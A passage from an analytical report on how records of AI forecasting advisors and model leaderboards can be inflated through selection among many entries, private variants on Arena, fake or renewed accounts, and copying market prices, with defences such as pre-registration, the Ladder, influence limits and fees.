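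A perfect record can arise by chance, without any cheating. If 1,024 unconnected operators each answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right, and that operator may sincerely believe its advisor is brilliant. Readers can't judge the winning record without knowing how many questions it covers and how many entries it beat.

### How many questions it takes to detect skill

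Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how much luck affects an advisor's edge over the market (the market's Brier score minus the advisor's). On a single question, the variance of the edge is:

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Here q is the event's true probability, b is the market price and p is the advisor's forecast. Luck matters most when the outcome is uncertain and the forecast is far from the price. An advisor that copies the price has an edge of zero, whatever the outcome. Over n unrelated questions, the standard error of the average edge is the square root of this variance, divided by √n.

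The table shows how many questions it takes to detect an edge of a given size. The test is set so that an advisor with no edge passes 5% of the time and one with the stated edge passes 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that each event has a 50% chance of happening and that forecasts are typically 15 percentage points from the market price.

| True edge over the market | Questions needed | Rounds of seven questions |
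|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 155 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

Under these assumptions, the smallest edge that a tournament of about 300 questions, like FutureEval's in spring 2026, could reliably detect is slightly above 0.02. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov think Foresight Arena could run 200 rounds a year. At that pace, it would take a year to detect an edge of 0.01 and four years to detect one of 0.005.

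The 15-point assumption may overstate how hard it is to detect small edges. An advisor that knows the true probability has an expected edge equal to the squared gap between its forecast and the price. An edge of 0.01 would then mean a typical gap of 10 points, and the same formula would require about 620 questions instead of 1,392. But the formula treats questions as independent, so a record with many questions about one election would need more of them.

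### How much selection adds

These sample sizes apply to an operator that enters one advisor. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov don't calculate what happens if it enters 50 and shows customers the best one. The simple model below is original to this report.

Suppose the market price is 50% on every question and that is always the true probability, so no advisor can have a real edge. The operator makes N entries, and each entry moves every forecast up or down by d at random. When an entry moves towards the outcome, its edge on that question is d − d². When it moves away, its edge is −d − d². On each question, an entry loses to the market by d² on average, and luck adds or subtracts d.

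Over n questions, the typical effect of luck on the average shrinks to d/√n. The luckiest of the N entries does better than average by about c times this amount, where c is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The best entry's expected edge is therefore about:

−d² + dc/√n

If d is tiny, even the luckiest entry gains almost nothing. If d is large, the certain loss of d² outweighs the luck. The operator does best with d = c/(2√n), which gives the best entry an expected edge of:

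c²/(4n)

For 50 entries, c is about 2.25. If there are also 50 questions, each entry should move its forecasts by about 16 percentage points, and the luckiest entry will appear to beat the market by 0.025. The table shows the results for other numbers of entries and questions.

| Entries | 50 questions | 350 questions | 1,400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.0036 | 0.0009 |
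| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.0075 | 0.0019 |

With 50 questions and 50 entries, an operator that knows nothing can match the edge of 0.01 to 0.03 that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect from good advisors, but with 350 questions it can't get close to that edge even with 1,000 entries. A long record is therefore a strong defence against selection, provided the questions are unrelated. If the 350 questions came in 50 groups of seven, and the questions within each group always had the same answer, they would protect no better than 50 questions, and the best of 50 entries would again show an edge of 0.025.

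The operator could also aim for statistical significance instead of a large edge. If 50 entries each move their forecasts by one percentage point over 350 questions, there is about an 80% chance that at least one passes the 5% test. Its edge would be only about 0.001, which is useless to a customer, but the operator could truthfully advertise a "statistically significant" advantage over the market.

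Real entries differ from this model in two ways. Versions of the same AI system tend to make similar mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. The versions may also differ in skill, in which case picking the best one is partly legitimate.

### Meta's 27 private variants

The best-documented case of AI providers testing many models and publishing only the best result comes from Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena had apparently removed private tests from the data it released, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons themselves between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had trained them and attributed 64 private models to ten providers, but couldn't identify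 the providers of another 14.

Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and Amazon had seven. The researchers found none from academic labs. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place. (That model also differed from the Llama 4 that Meta released for general use.)

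The counts are based on the models' replies about who made them. Some attributions rest on a single reply, and replies from a model that another company built from Llama might also name Meta. But most of Meta's variants on the main leaderboard were identified from many replies, and Arena didn't dispute the total in its published response. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

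### What the extra variants were worth

Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that tests many variants and publishes the best, but their paper gives two different results. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. The appendix's formula supports the smaller figure. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the appendix's examples, the formula gives about 51 points for 20 variants and 45 for ten. A model with a 50-point advantage wins about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal model.

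Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, adds that the simulation didn't use the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses to turn votes into scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win about 52% of the time against an equally strong model. It expected even this gain to fade as new users voted.

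Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The technical note describes a simulation of identical variants, where any gain is luck. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, not far from Arena's 11. Their approximation is too high for 50 entries, and the exact expected maximum gives about 14 points.

Their larger figures also include real differences between variants. If the true scores of 50 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant received 3,000 votes, the top scorer would be about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 points would come from a real advantage with Arena's voters and about 4 from luck.

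Arena argues that helping providers find their best models "is a good thing", and it is right that a score is not false just because the provider tried other versions first. The argument is less convincing on fairness, because a provider that enters only one variant has no others to choose from. The variant that Arena's voters like most also may not be the best at anything else.

Private variants can also help providers because each one brings in more prompts from Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it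 doesn't rule out an advantage from having more data.

Singh and colleagues also tested selection on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the error bands, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a provider can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. With error bands this wide, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points above its true level.

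### Arena's rules in 2026

Private testing is a large part of Arena's work. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

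Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows providers to test several variants before a release. Arena privately shares a variant's results with the provider once the variant has enough votes, at least 1,000 and usually more. The provider can withdraw an unreleased variant early but can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The rules don't require Arena to publish the scores or the number of unreleased variants.

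Arena's main safeguard is to label an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has received enough fresh votes after its release. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 rule improves on this by covering every model tested anonymously, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

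If Arena combines the test votes with fresh ones, the remaining bias depends on the number of fresh votes. An 11-point bias from 3,000 test votes would fall to about 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes, and to 1 point after 30,000. The initial bias could also be larger if the tests were shorter, since with only 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average. Arena could remove the bias immediately by basing the public score on fresh votes alone.

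### Correcting for the number of entries

If a record keeper knows how many entries an operator made, it can require stronger evidence for the best one. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false success by the number of entries, so 50 entries would lower it from 5% to 0.1%. Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 would then take about 870 questions instead of 348.

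The correction is stricter than necessary if the entries are similar. Fifty copies of an advisor that always give the same answers together have only one chance to score well by luck. The keeper may also not know how many entries there were.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer convincing. That number depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, meaning how much good or bad luck they share. In the paper's main scenarios, 27 correlated variants require the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

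They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on fixed tests, and examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different providers. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to be statistically significant even if the provider had tested only one model. Hidden selection makes little difference to rankings like these because most gaps between neighbours could already be due to chance.

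In Yang and Chen's basic calculation, the first-placed model's lead in the leaderboard's original version could withstand 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not 27 unless their scores were strongly correlated. The third-placed model's lead could not withstand three. A model in fourth place on the second version had a lead that withstood 27 under all the adjustments in their main comparison. These results don't show how many variants a provider actually tested.

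Outsiders can easily misjudge the correlation between entries. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the variants' answers had a correlation of 0.90 across all questions, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to a test of 1,319 maths problems and a general knowledge test of 14,042 questions. The smaller test accounted for about 91% of the random variation in the score, and the variants agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen treated the larger test as a random sample of subjects rather than of single questions, the correlation between scores rose to 0.92. Anyone analysing a forecasting record has to make the same choice, between sampling by event and by question, whenever several questions depend on one event.

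### Registering entries and retesting the winner

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every result, including those of private variants, and let nobody withdraw a score. They also suggest a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time per provider. If the variants are identical, luck raises the top score among three less than half as much as the top score among 27. But because the limit applies only to simultaneous tests, a provider could test three more variants the following month.

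Companies have legitimate reasons to test unfinished products in private, and they couldn't do so if every result were published. A record keeper could instead require each operator to name its main entry before a round begins. The operator could then run as many experimental entries as it liked, but only the named entry would count towards the advertised record. Yang and Chen similarly recommend asking for the number of candidates and a record of how the provider settled on the set before seeing any results. They warn that a declared number doesn't prove the provider followed this procedure.

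Another remedy is to let the operator choose its best entry however it likes, then start that entry's public record from zero. In the model of 50 ignorant entries, the luckiest appears to beat the market by 0.025 over the first 50 questions. On new questions it should lose to the market by 0.025 on average, because its changes to the price are random and its earlier luck won't carry over. The remedy works even if nobody else knows how many entries the operator tried, as long as the operator enters only one in the new test.

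Mutual funds provide evidence that selectively published records mislead customers. Investment companies sometimes start several small funds privately, then open only some of them to the public after seeing how they perform, a practice called incubation. Richard Evans found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010) that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk. When they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other new funds, but their performance advantage then disappeared. Evans found that researchers could remove the bias by excluding funds' early returns, based on either the fund's age or the date it received a public ticker symbol. A record keeper could similarly discard an AI advisor's results from before its public launch.

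At 200 rounds a year, Foresight Arena would need about three months to collect 350 new answers from an advisor that restarts its record. An operator that updates its product every month might never complete a public record for any one version.

### Repeated submissions and the Ladder

Fixed benchmarks and backtests create a further problem because operators can submit repeatedly on the same questions and learn from each score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an operator submits 100 sheets of random answers. The best sheet will get about 54% right. But the operator can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will get about 60% right, or about 79% if the operator starts with 1,000 random sheets. Random answers to new questions would still be only about 50% right.

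Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a defence in *The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions* (2015). The keeper scores each submission on the hidden answers and compares it with the operator's best published score so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the keeper rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step and publishes it. Otherwise, the keeper shows the old score again. An operator who submits many random sheets therefore usually can't tell which of them did slightly better than average.

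Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the published score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far, even if the operator uses all earlier feedback to design the next one. For k submissions on n questions, and with a suitable step size, the maximum error is proportional to:

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so adding many more barely weakens the guarantee. The number of questions matters much more. Ignoring the constant multiplier, the formula gives a worst-case limit of about 0.3 for 50 submissions on 350 questions, and lowering it to 0.02 takes more than 2 million questions. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's tests, where it resisted attacks and still gave useful rankings on real entries from a Kaggle competition. But the proof alone isn't enough to certify the small differences between leading forecasters.

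The Ladder is less necessary for a live record if each entry gets only one attempt at each question, before anyone knows the answer. It is a sensible addition to a reusable benchmark, but the keeper must also hide the results of individual questions and apply a single ladder across all of an operator's accounts. With separate ladders, 20 accounts would give the operator 20 sources of feedback.

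## Accounts that cost nothing: fake identities and fresh starts

A limit on each operator, such as one named entry or one shared ladder, works only if the record keeper knows which accounts belong to the same operator. On a system that anyone can join, the keeper usually can't tell. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur argued that one party can always pose as many unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity. Computer scientists have called this a Sybil attack ever since.

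### Why tests can't count the people behind accounts

Without an authority, a keeper can test newcomers itself or accept those that existing members vouch for. A useful test is a task that one party couldn't do for two identities at once. Douceur considers three such tasks: answering within a short time, storing a large amount of random data, and solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation.

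All three tests are weak when entrants have unequal resources. If the smallest honest entrant can pass the test, an attacker with 1,000 times the resources can pass it 1,000 times. Every account must also take the test at the same time, or an attacker can pass, free its computer and pass again under another name. Storage is a partial exception, since the keeper can repeatedly ask for pieces of the data, but honest entrants would then have to give up most of their disk space for as long as they took part.

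Vouching makes it easier to add fake accounts. Suppose a keeper accepts any account that five members vouch for. An attacker that gets five fake accounts accepted can then add as many as it likes. Even an attacker with few resources can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. If there are 100 honest members, it can pass five members' tests under one name and another five members' tests under the next, until it has 20 accepted accounts.

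Systems that seem to work without a central authority often rely on one indirectly. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that assigns them. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for these addresses would weaken the network's protection against fake identities, although the feature had nothing to do with the network.

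AI probably makes it much easier for one person to pose as many. Douceur's paper opens with a remark by the researcher Judith Donath that, according to some, a person can have as many online personas as they have "time and energy to create". Fifty accounts that each explain their forecasts on 300 questions need 15,000 explanations, which is an enormous job for a person but routine for a language model. The accounts can also share research. At the $8 per forecast that one commercial system charged, researching all 300 questions once would cost $2,400, and a cheap model could then vary the probabilities and wording for each account.

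### Many accounts at once, or one after another

An operator can use free accounts to run many advisors at once and advertise the luckiest. It can also run a single advisor, drop it if the record is bad, and return under a new name. This fresh start is slower but harder to spot, because the operator never has two accounts active at the same time.

If an advisor with no skill has a 5% chance of passing a significance test after 350 questions, an operator with 14 unrelated accounts has about an even chance that at least one passes. At the 200 rounds a year that Foresight Arena could run, building all 14 records would take three months if the accounts run at the same time and three and a half years if they run one after another. Requiring a long record therefore slows down fresh starts much more than it slows down an operator with many accounts.

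### Why newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied fresh starts with a simple game. Members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history of every name. In each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

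A group whose members have permanent names can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer. The group can fix this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means they have to cooperate even though established members sometimes cheat them, until others accept them as established. Anyone who cheats and changes names has to go through this again, so they no longer gain by cheating.

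These dues apply to honest newcomers too. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the dues lower the average gain per round from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. The group could in theory avoid the dues by threatening to stop all cooperation after a single offence, but then one slip or one malicious member would end cooperation for everyone.

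Friedman and Resnick treat reputation as a reason to behave well, not as evidence of skill, so the 5% loss doesn't apply directly to AI advisors. But the same constraint holds, because if customers treat an unknown advisor better than one with a bad record, every operator with a bad record has a reason to start again.

Suppose honest new advisors match the market on average, and an equal number of apparent newcomers are failed advisors that score 0.04 worse than the market. A customer who can't tell them apart should expect a new advisor to score 0.02 worse. The customer will therefore prefer an established advisor known to score 0.01 worse, even though the typical honest newcomer is better.

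### Entry fees and names issued once

An entry fee also discourages fresh starts, but it is hard to find a fee that suits everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy members care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do, and members stay for ten rounds on average. A member gains 1 more each time it cheats and returns than it would by cooperating. The fee must be at least 100 to deter a wealthy member, but a poor member can expect to gain only 10 in total. A fee that deters a large AI company might exclude a student with a good forecasting bot.

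Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An issuer can provide these names without learning which one belongs to whom:

1. The person creates a new pair of cryptographic keys. The public key will serve as the pseudonym.
2. The person disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, then signs the request with a key tied to their real identity.
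3. The issuer checks that this person hasn't already received a name in the community, and signs the disguised key without seeing the original.
4. The person removes the disguise. The issuer's signature remains valid, so anyone can check that the pseudonym is genuine.

Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside. People can still join under ordinary names, but other members have reason to distrust them. In the model, members cooperate fully again except when they make mistakes, and honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust.

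An AI advisor's name would have to belong to its operator, because anyone can copy software. But one owner can set up several companies, so whoever issues the names would need to know who controls each company, which is harder than checking that a person hasn't applied before.

### Whether a new version should inherit the old record

Operators often have an honest reason to start again, because they have released a new version. The keeper must then decide whether the old record still counts. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay let users change names but attached their old feedback to the new name. They add that this may have been futile, since a user could register again with a different email address.

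The main argument for making a new version inherit the old one's record is that an operator could otherwise erase a bad record by making a trivial change and calling the result version 2. The old record is also useful evidence about the new version when the same team built both with similar methods.

A new version of an advisor may be much better or much worse than the old one. If it inherits the full record, years of old scores could hide a real improvement, and an operator with an excellent record could switch to a cheaper, weaker model while keeping its reputation. If inheritance is optional, operators will present an advisor as a successor when the old record is good and as a new product when it is bad, so the record keeper needs one inheritance rule for all operators.

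A reasonable compromise is to start the new version from its predecessor's score but let new results soon outweigh it. Suppose the keeper counts the old record as 100 questions, however long it was, and that the predecessor's edge over the market was −0.02 while the new version's is +0.02. The combined figure would reach zero after 100 new questions and +0.01 after 300. The page could also show the new version's own results separately. The right weight for the old record depends on how well earlier versions' scores have predicted their successors', which a keeper with enough history could check.

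None of this works if the keeper doesn't know who operates the new version. In Foresight Arena, each advisor's identity is a standard type of blockchain token that owners can normally transfer. An operator could create a new token to escape a bad record, or buy one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled owners sell their names to less skilled ones, so a good name becomes weaker evidence of skill.

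### Reputation rules that resist fake accounts

Many reputation systems calculate an account's standing from other accounts' ratings of it. Such a system is symmetric if reputations depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on which accounts gave them. According to the computer scientist Jonathan Traupman, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that every symmetric system is vulnerable to fake identities.

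In the proof, an attacker can create a fake copy of the whole network, duplicating every account and rating. A symmetric rule must then give the copy of the most respected account the same reputation as the original.

A rule can avoid this by starting from an account that the keeper already trusts. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such rules are safe. One rule treats trust like water flowing out from the trusted account. If the honest accounts pass only 3 units of trust to an attacker, none of its fake accounts can receive more than 3. However, if the rule calculates each account's reputation separately, 50 fake accounts could each show 3 units.

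A Brier score depends on outcomes, not ratings, so fake accounts can't improve it by praising one another. They can, however, raise a peer score by forecasting badly on the same questions. Cheng and Friedman's result matters more for recommendations that nobody can score, where a record may have to rely on customers' ratings.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise a method they introduced in 2007 for systems that recommend films, books or websites. It allows fake accounts but limits the harm they can do. A similar method could protect a page that combines many advisors' forecasts into one:

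1. Give each new account a small allowance, equal to c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and c is the total damage its designers will accept.
2. When an account submits a forecast, move the combined forecast towards it, but only so far that the worst possible outcome would use up the account's allowance.
3. When the true answer is known, calculate how much the move reduced or increased the error of the combined forecast.
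4. Add any reduction to the account's allowance, or subtract any increase.

An account can therefore never do more than c/n of net damage, and n accounts together can't do more than c.

Suppose the allowance is 0.01 on the Brier scale, the combined forecast starts each question at 50%, and a new account says 90% every time. On the first question, the account can move the combined forecast only to 51%. If the event happens, the account's allowance nearly doubles. If the account keeps being right, it can move the next forecasts to 52%, 54%, 57%, 62%, 71% and 81%, and it has its full influence on the eighth question. A hundred such accounts can add at most 1 to the combined forecast's total Brier score across all questions.

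The method wastes some good advice because it also limits the influence of honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest account grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. In the example, halving the starting allowance would delay full influence by only about one question. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better. A system that is safe against an unlimited number of fake accounts must ignore everyone's advice.

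The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker's rating might still do harm by misleading the accounts that respond to it. The influence limiter also protects only the combined forecast, so an operator with 100 accounts could still advertise the one with the best individual record.

### Paying for measured progress

Contests with prize money have the same problem. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests in which people and AI agents keep improving a shared solution, such as a faster way to train a language model. Each improvement becomes public, and the next entrant builds on it. Nobody checks which accounts belong to the same person.

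In their example, Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, then Alice raises it to 14 in two steps of 5. If the contest pays $600 for the largest total gain and $400 for the second largest, Alice wins $600. If she submits her two steps under different names, each name has a larger gain than Carol's, and Alice wins both prizes, a total of $1,000.

Zanolini and Le recommend paying for each step according to a price curve fixed in advance. If Φ(x) is the value of reaching score x, a step from a to b earns:

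Φ(b) − Φ(a)

At $100 a point, Alice earns $1,000 for her ten points whether she uses one name or several. If she splits a step in two, the payments add up to the same total because the value of the intermediate score cancels out. Someone who copies her work and improves it by 0.01 points earns only $1. Zanolini and Le proved that, among rules that look only at a step's start and end scores, the only ones that never reward splitting or merging steps are those that pay the value of the end score minus the value of the start score. The proof assumes the scores are exact.

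They also replayed part of a real contest with a $20,000 budget, which aimed to speed up a defence of Bitcoin against quantum computers. On the only track they had data for, the winner of the second period would have received $6,000. That person would have won both the first and second prizes, worth $9,600 together, by dividing the same work between two accounts. Under the proposed rule, a second account would not have increased the winnings.

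Zanolini and Le don't accuse anyone of doing this. The official ranking also included a second track, and the same contestant came second in it, so the $9,600 is what the prize schedule would have paid on one track alone.

### Why noisy scores bring the problem back

Random variation in scores gives people a new reason to submit repeatedly. Zanolini and Le trained a small language model and tested a change that only renamed a variable. With one test run per check, the renaming appeared to improve the model in 8 of 20 attempts. At $100 per unit of measured progress, it would have earned $8,480.

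If scores have normally distributed noise, a contest that never takes money back provably must either pay useless submissions something on average or pay nobody. A useless submission can by luck get any score that a good one can, so a rule that pays for good scores will sometimes pay for useless work. Free accounts let an operator try as often as it likes.

Their remedy is to charge a fee for each submission and to base the payment on fresh test runs, not on those that got the submission accepted. In their simulation, an operator that submitted 100 useless copies made these average profits:

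| Payment rule | Operator's average profit |
|---|---|
| Pay on the runs that decided acceptance | $16,707 |
| Pay on fresh runs | $6,172 |
| Pay on fresh runs and charge $61.78 per submission | about zero |

Honest contestants paid an average of about $124 in fees out of earnings of $1,005. The fee also depends on a limit on noise that nobody can enforce, because contestants write the code that produces the noise. Useless submissions that were twice as noisy as expected made $10,036 despite the fee. The rule doesn't cap total payments, and the prize fund ended below zero in 35% to 42% of simulated contests.

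### From paying for progress to publishing accuracy

Part of this applies to forecasting. Suppose a sponsor pays advisors for their total edge over the market across all questions, and charges them when the total is negative. An advisor with an average edge of 0.02 per question on 350 questions has a total of 7. If it splits the questions evenly between two accounts, each has a total of 3.5 on average. The two still add up to 7, so the advisor gains nothing by splitting.

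Fresh starts break a scoring system that relies on penalizing losses, because an operator can abandon a losing account and open a new one. The outcomes of events add noise to an account's record, much as noisy test runs add noise to a test score. Forecasters also control the amount of noise, since a forecast further from the market price leads to a bigger win or loss.

An entry fee can offset this advantage. Suppose the market prices are the true probabilities and the questions resolve one at a time. The chance that an ignorant account's total edge ever reaches a is then at most e^(−2a). An operator that plans to stop there can expect to gain at most a × e^(−2a), which is never more than 0.184. The same limit holds for any other plan. If the sponsor paid $1,000 per unit of total edge, a fee of $184 per account would remove the expected profit from luck. An advisor with an edge of 0.02 would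 still expect about $7,000 over 350 questions. The fee would have to be higher if many questions depended on one event and resolved together.

Public records don't usually reward operators this way. Customers look for the best average or the highest rank, so an operator gains from its best account and loses little from the others. Zanolini and Le's rule can protect a prize fund, but it can't stop an operator from showing customers only its luckiest account.

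### Identity checks in practice

Metaculus allows each person to enter a competition only once, and forbids using extra email addresses, identities or devices to enter again. Anyone who breaks the rule loses all their entries. Before paying a prize, Metaculus can ask for proof of identity, tax forms and bank details, so an operator that wanted to collect prizes from 20 secret accounts would probably need 20 people willing to claim them in their own names. An operator that only wants a high rank to advertise could avoid these checks by not claiming a prize.

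Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user. Developers must also share their code or describe how their bot works, and let Metaculus inspect the code. By inspecting it, Metaculus could find that two supposedly unrelated bots are nearly identical, though an operator might hide the similarity by rewriting one of them with an AI coding tool.

Foresight Arena checks much less, limiting each address to one commitment per round. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this "Sybil resistance without staking" (staking means putting down a deposit), but an operator can make more commitments by using more addresses. They list a staking system as future work.

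A deposit would help mainly against abandoned accounts. Suppose an operator had to deposit $500 for each address and got it back after revealing that address's forecasts for 350 questions. An operator that opened 128 addresses and abandoned all but the best would lose $63,500. If it completed the questions for all 128, it would get its $64,000 back and could still advertise only the best one. A nonrefundable fee would discourage both practices, but it would also cost honest entrants more.

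Zanolini and Le mention personhood credentials as another option, which would let people show online that they are real, ideally without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick's once-only names, an early version of the same idea, illustrate the privacy risks. Somebody has to verify each person's real identity first, and the issuer learns who has obtained a name. The issuer may also be able to guess whose name it is if it appears just after somebody requests one, so Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting a random time before using it. Everything a person does in one community also stays attached to a single name, so one leak can expose all of it.

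Friedman and Resnick defend anonymity with examples such as whistleblowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses. The case for anonymity is weaker for a company that sells advice, which can reasonably be expected to give its name, than for an independent developer whose forecasts might anger an employer or a government.

Even a perfect credential proves only that a real person is behind an account. An operator could pay people to lend it their credentials, and a company with 200 employees might be able to borrow them from its own staff. A record keeper could therefore verify and publish who operates each commercial advisor, while letting others take part under pseudonyms marked as unverified.

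## Copying and collusion between advisors

Even if every account has a different, verified owner, the answers may not be independent. An advisor can repeat the market price or a rival's forecast, and two operators can agree on what to report. Advisors can also give nearly the same answers without any contact, because they run on similar language models.

Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of a strike on the commuter's train line at 78%, and an advisor looks up the price and repeats it. The advisor will usually score well, since market prices are more accurate than most forecasters, but the commuter could have looked up the price for free.

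### How much of a score comes from the market price

ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for every market question, so copying takes no effort. Even so, after correcting for multiple tests, Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries he examined in August 2026 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Some of the 442 entrants that Dominus describes as worse than the price they were shown may only have matched it. These tests compare entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. The price entrants saw was ten days older and less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767, so an entry that repeated it exactly would score about 0.008 worse than the later price.

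A fairer comparison uses the score of a pure copier, which submits the displayed price on every question. The table shows this score on the Brier Index, ForecastBench's percentage scale, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copier of the displayed price | 70.93 |
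| A copier of the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no better than the copier of the displayed price. The copier's score changes as questions resolve, so it has to be recalculated for each date.

The first two rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 paired runs, by a median of about 16 points. Models given the price still did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged, and without it they did little better than the 50 points they would get by always forecasting 50%.

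These paired runs show that the price caused the improvement, but nobody has published similar runs for outside entries such as Cassi's. For those entries, the only evidence of copying is how closely their forecasts match market prices. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. This suggests copying, but half of the market questions had prices close to 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would give a similar answer. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

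### Whether copying undermines the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's claim of parity doesn't depend on either side beating the market. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat it on their own questions when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to test these two alone because others had already singled them out. But if none of the 90 strongest entries had a real edge, about two of them would still be this far ahead by chance.

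The institute's view that market questions are the better test of judgement is more open to doubt, because much of the judgement in an entry that starts from the market price can come from the people who set that price.

Good Judgment criticizes the institute's July 2026 post on parity for not mentioning copying, even though the institute had earlier reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. However, Dominus notes that the institute has been open about the advantage of seeing the price and publishes a separate leaderboard without the entries that had it.

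Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation for one decision included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which is more direct evidence of copying than a correlation. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen. Good Judgment's main example of human skill also shows only a small advantage over the market. Its forecasters were certain of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market put the probability in the low 90s. If the market price was 93%, their certainty improved on the market's Brier score by only 0.005.

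### Whether an advisor adds anything to the price

An advisor can be useful without beating the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that the system's forecasts were slightly less accurate than market prices, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone.

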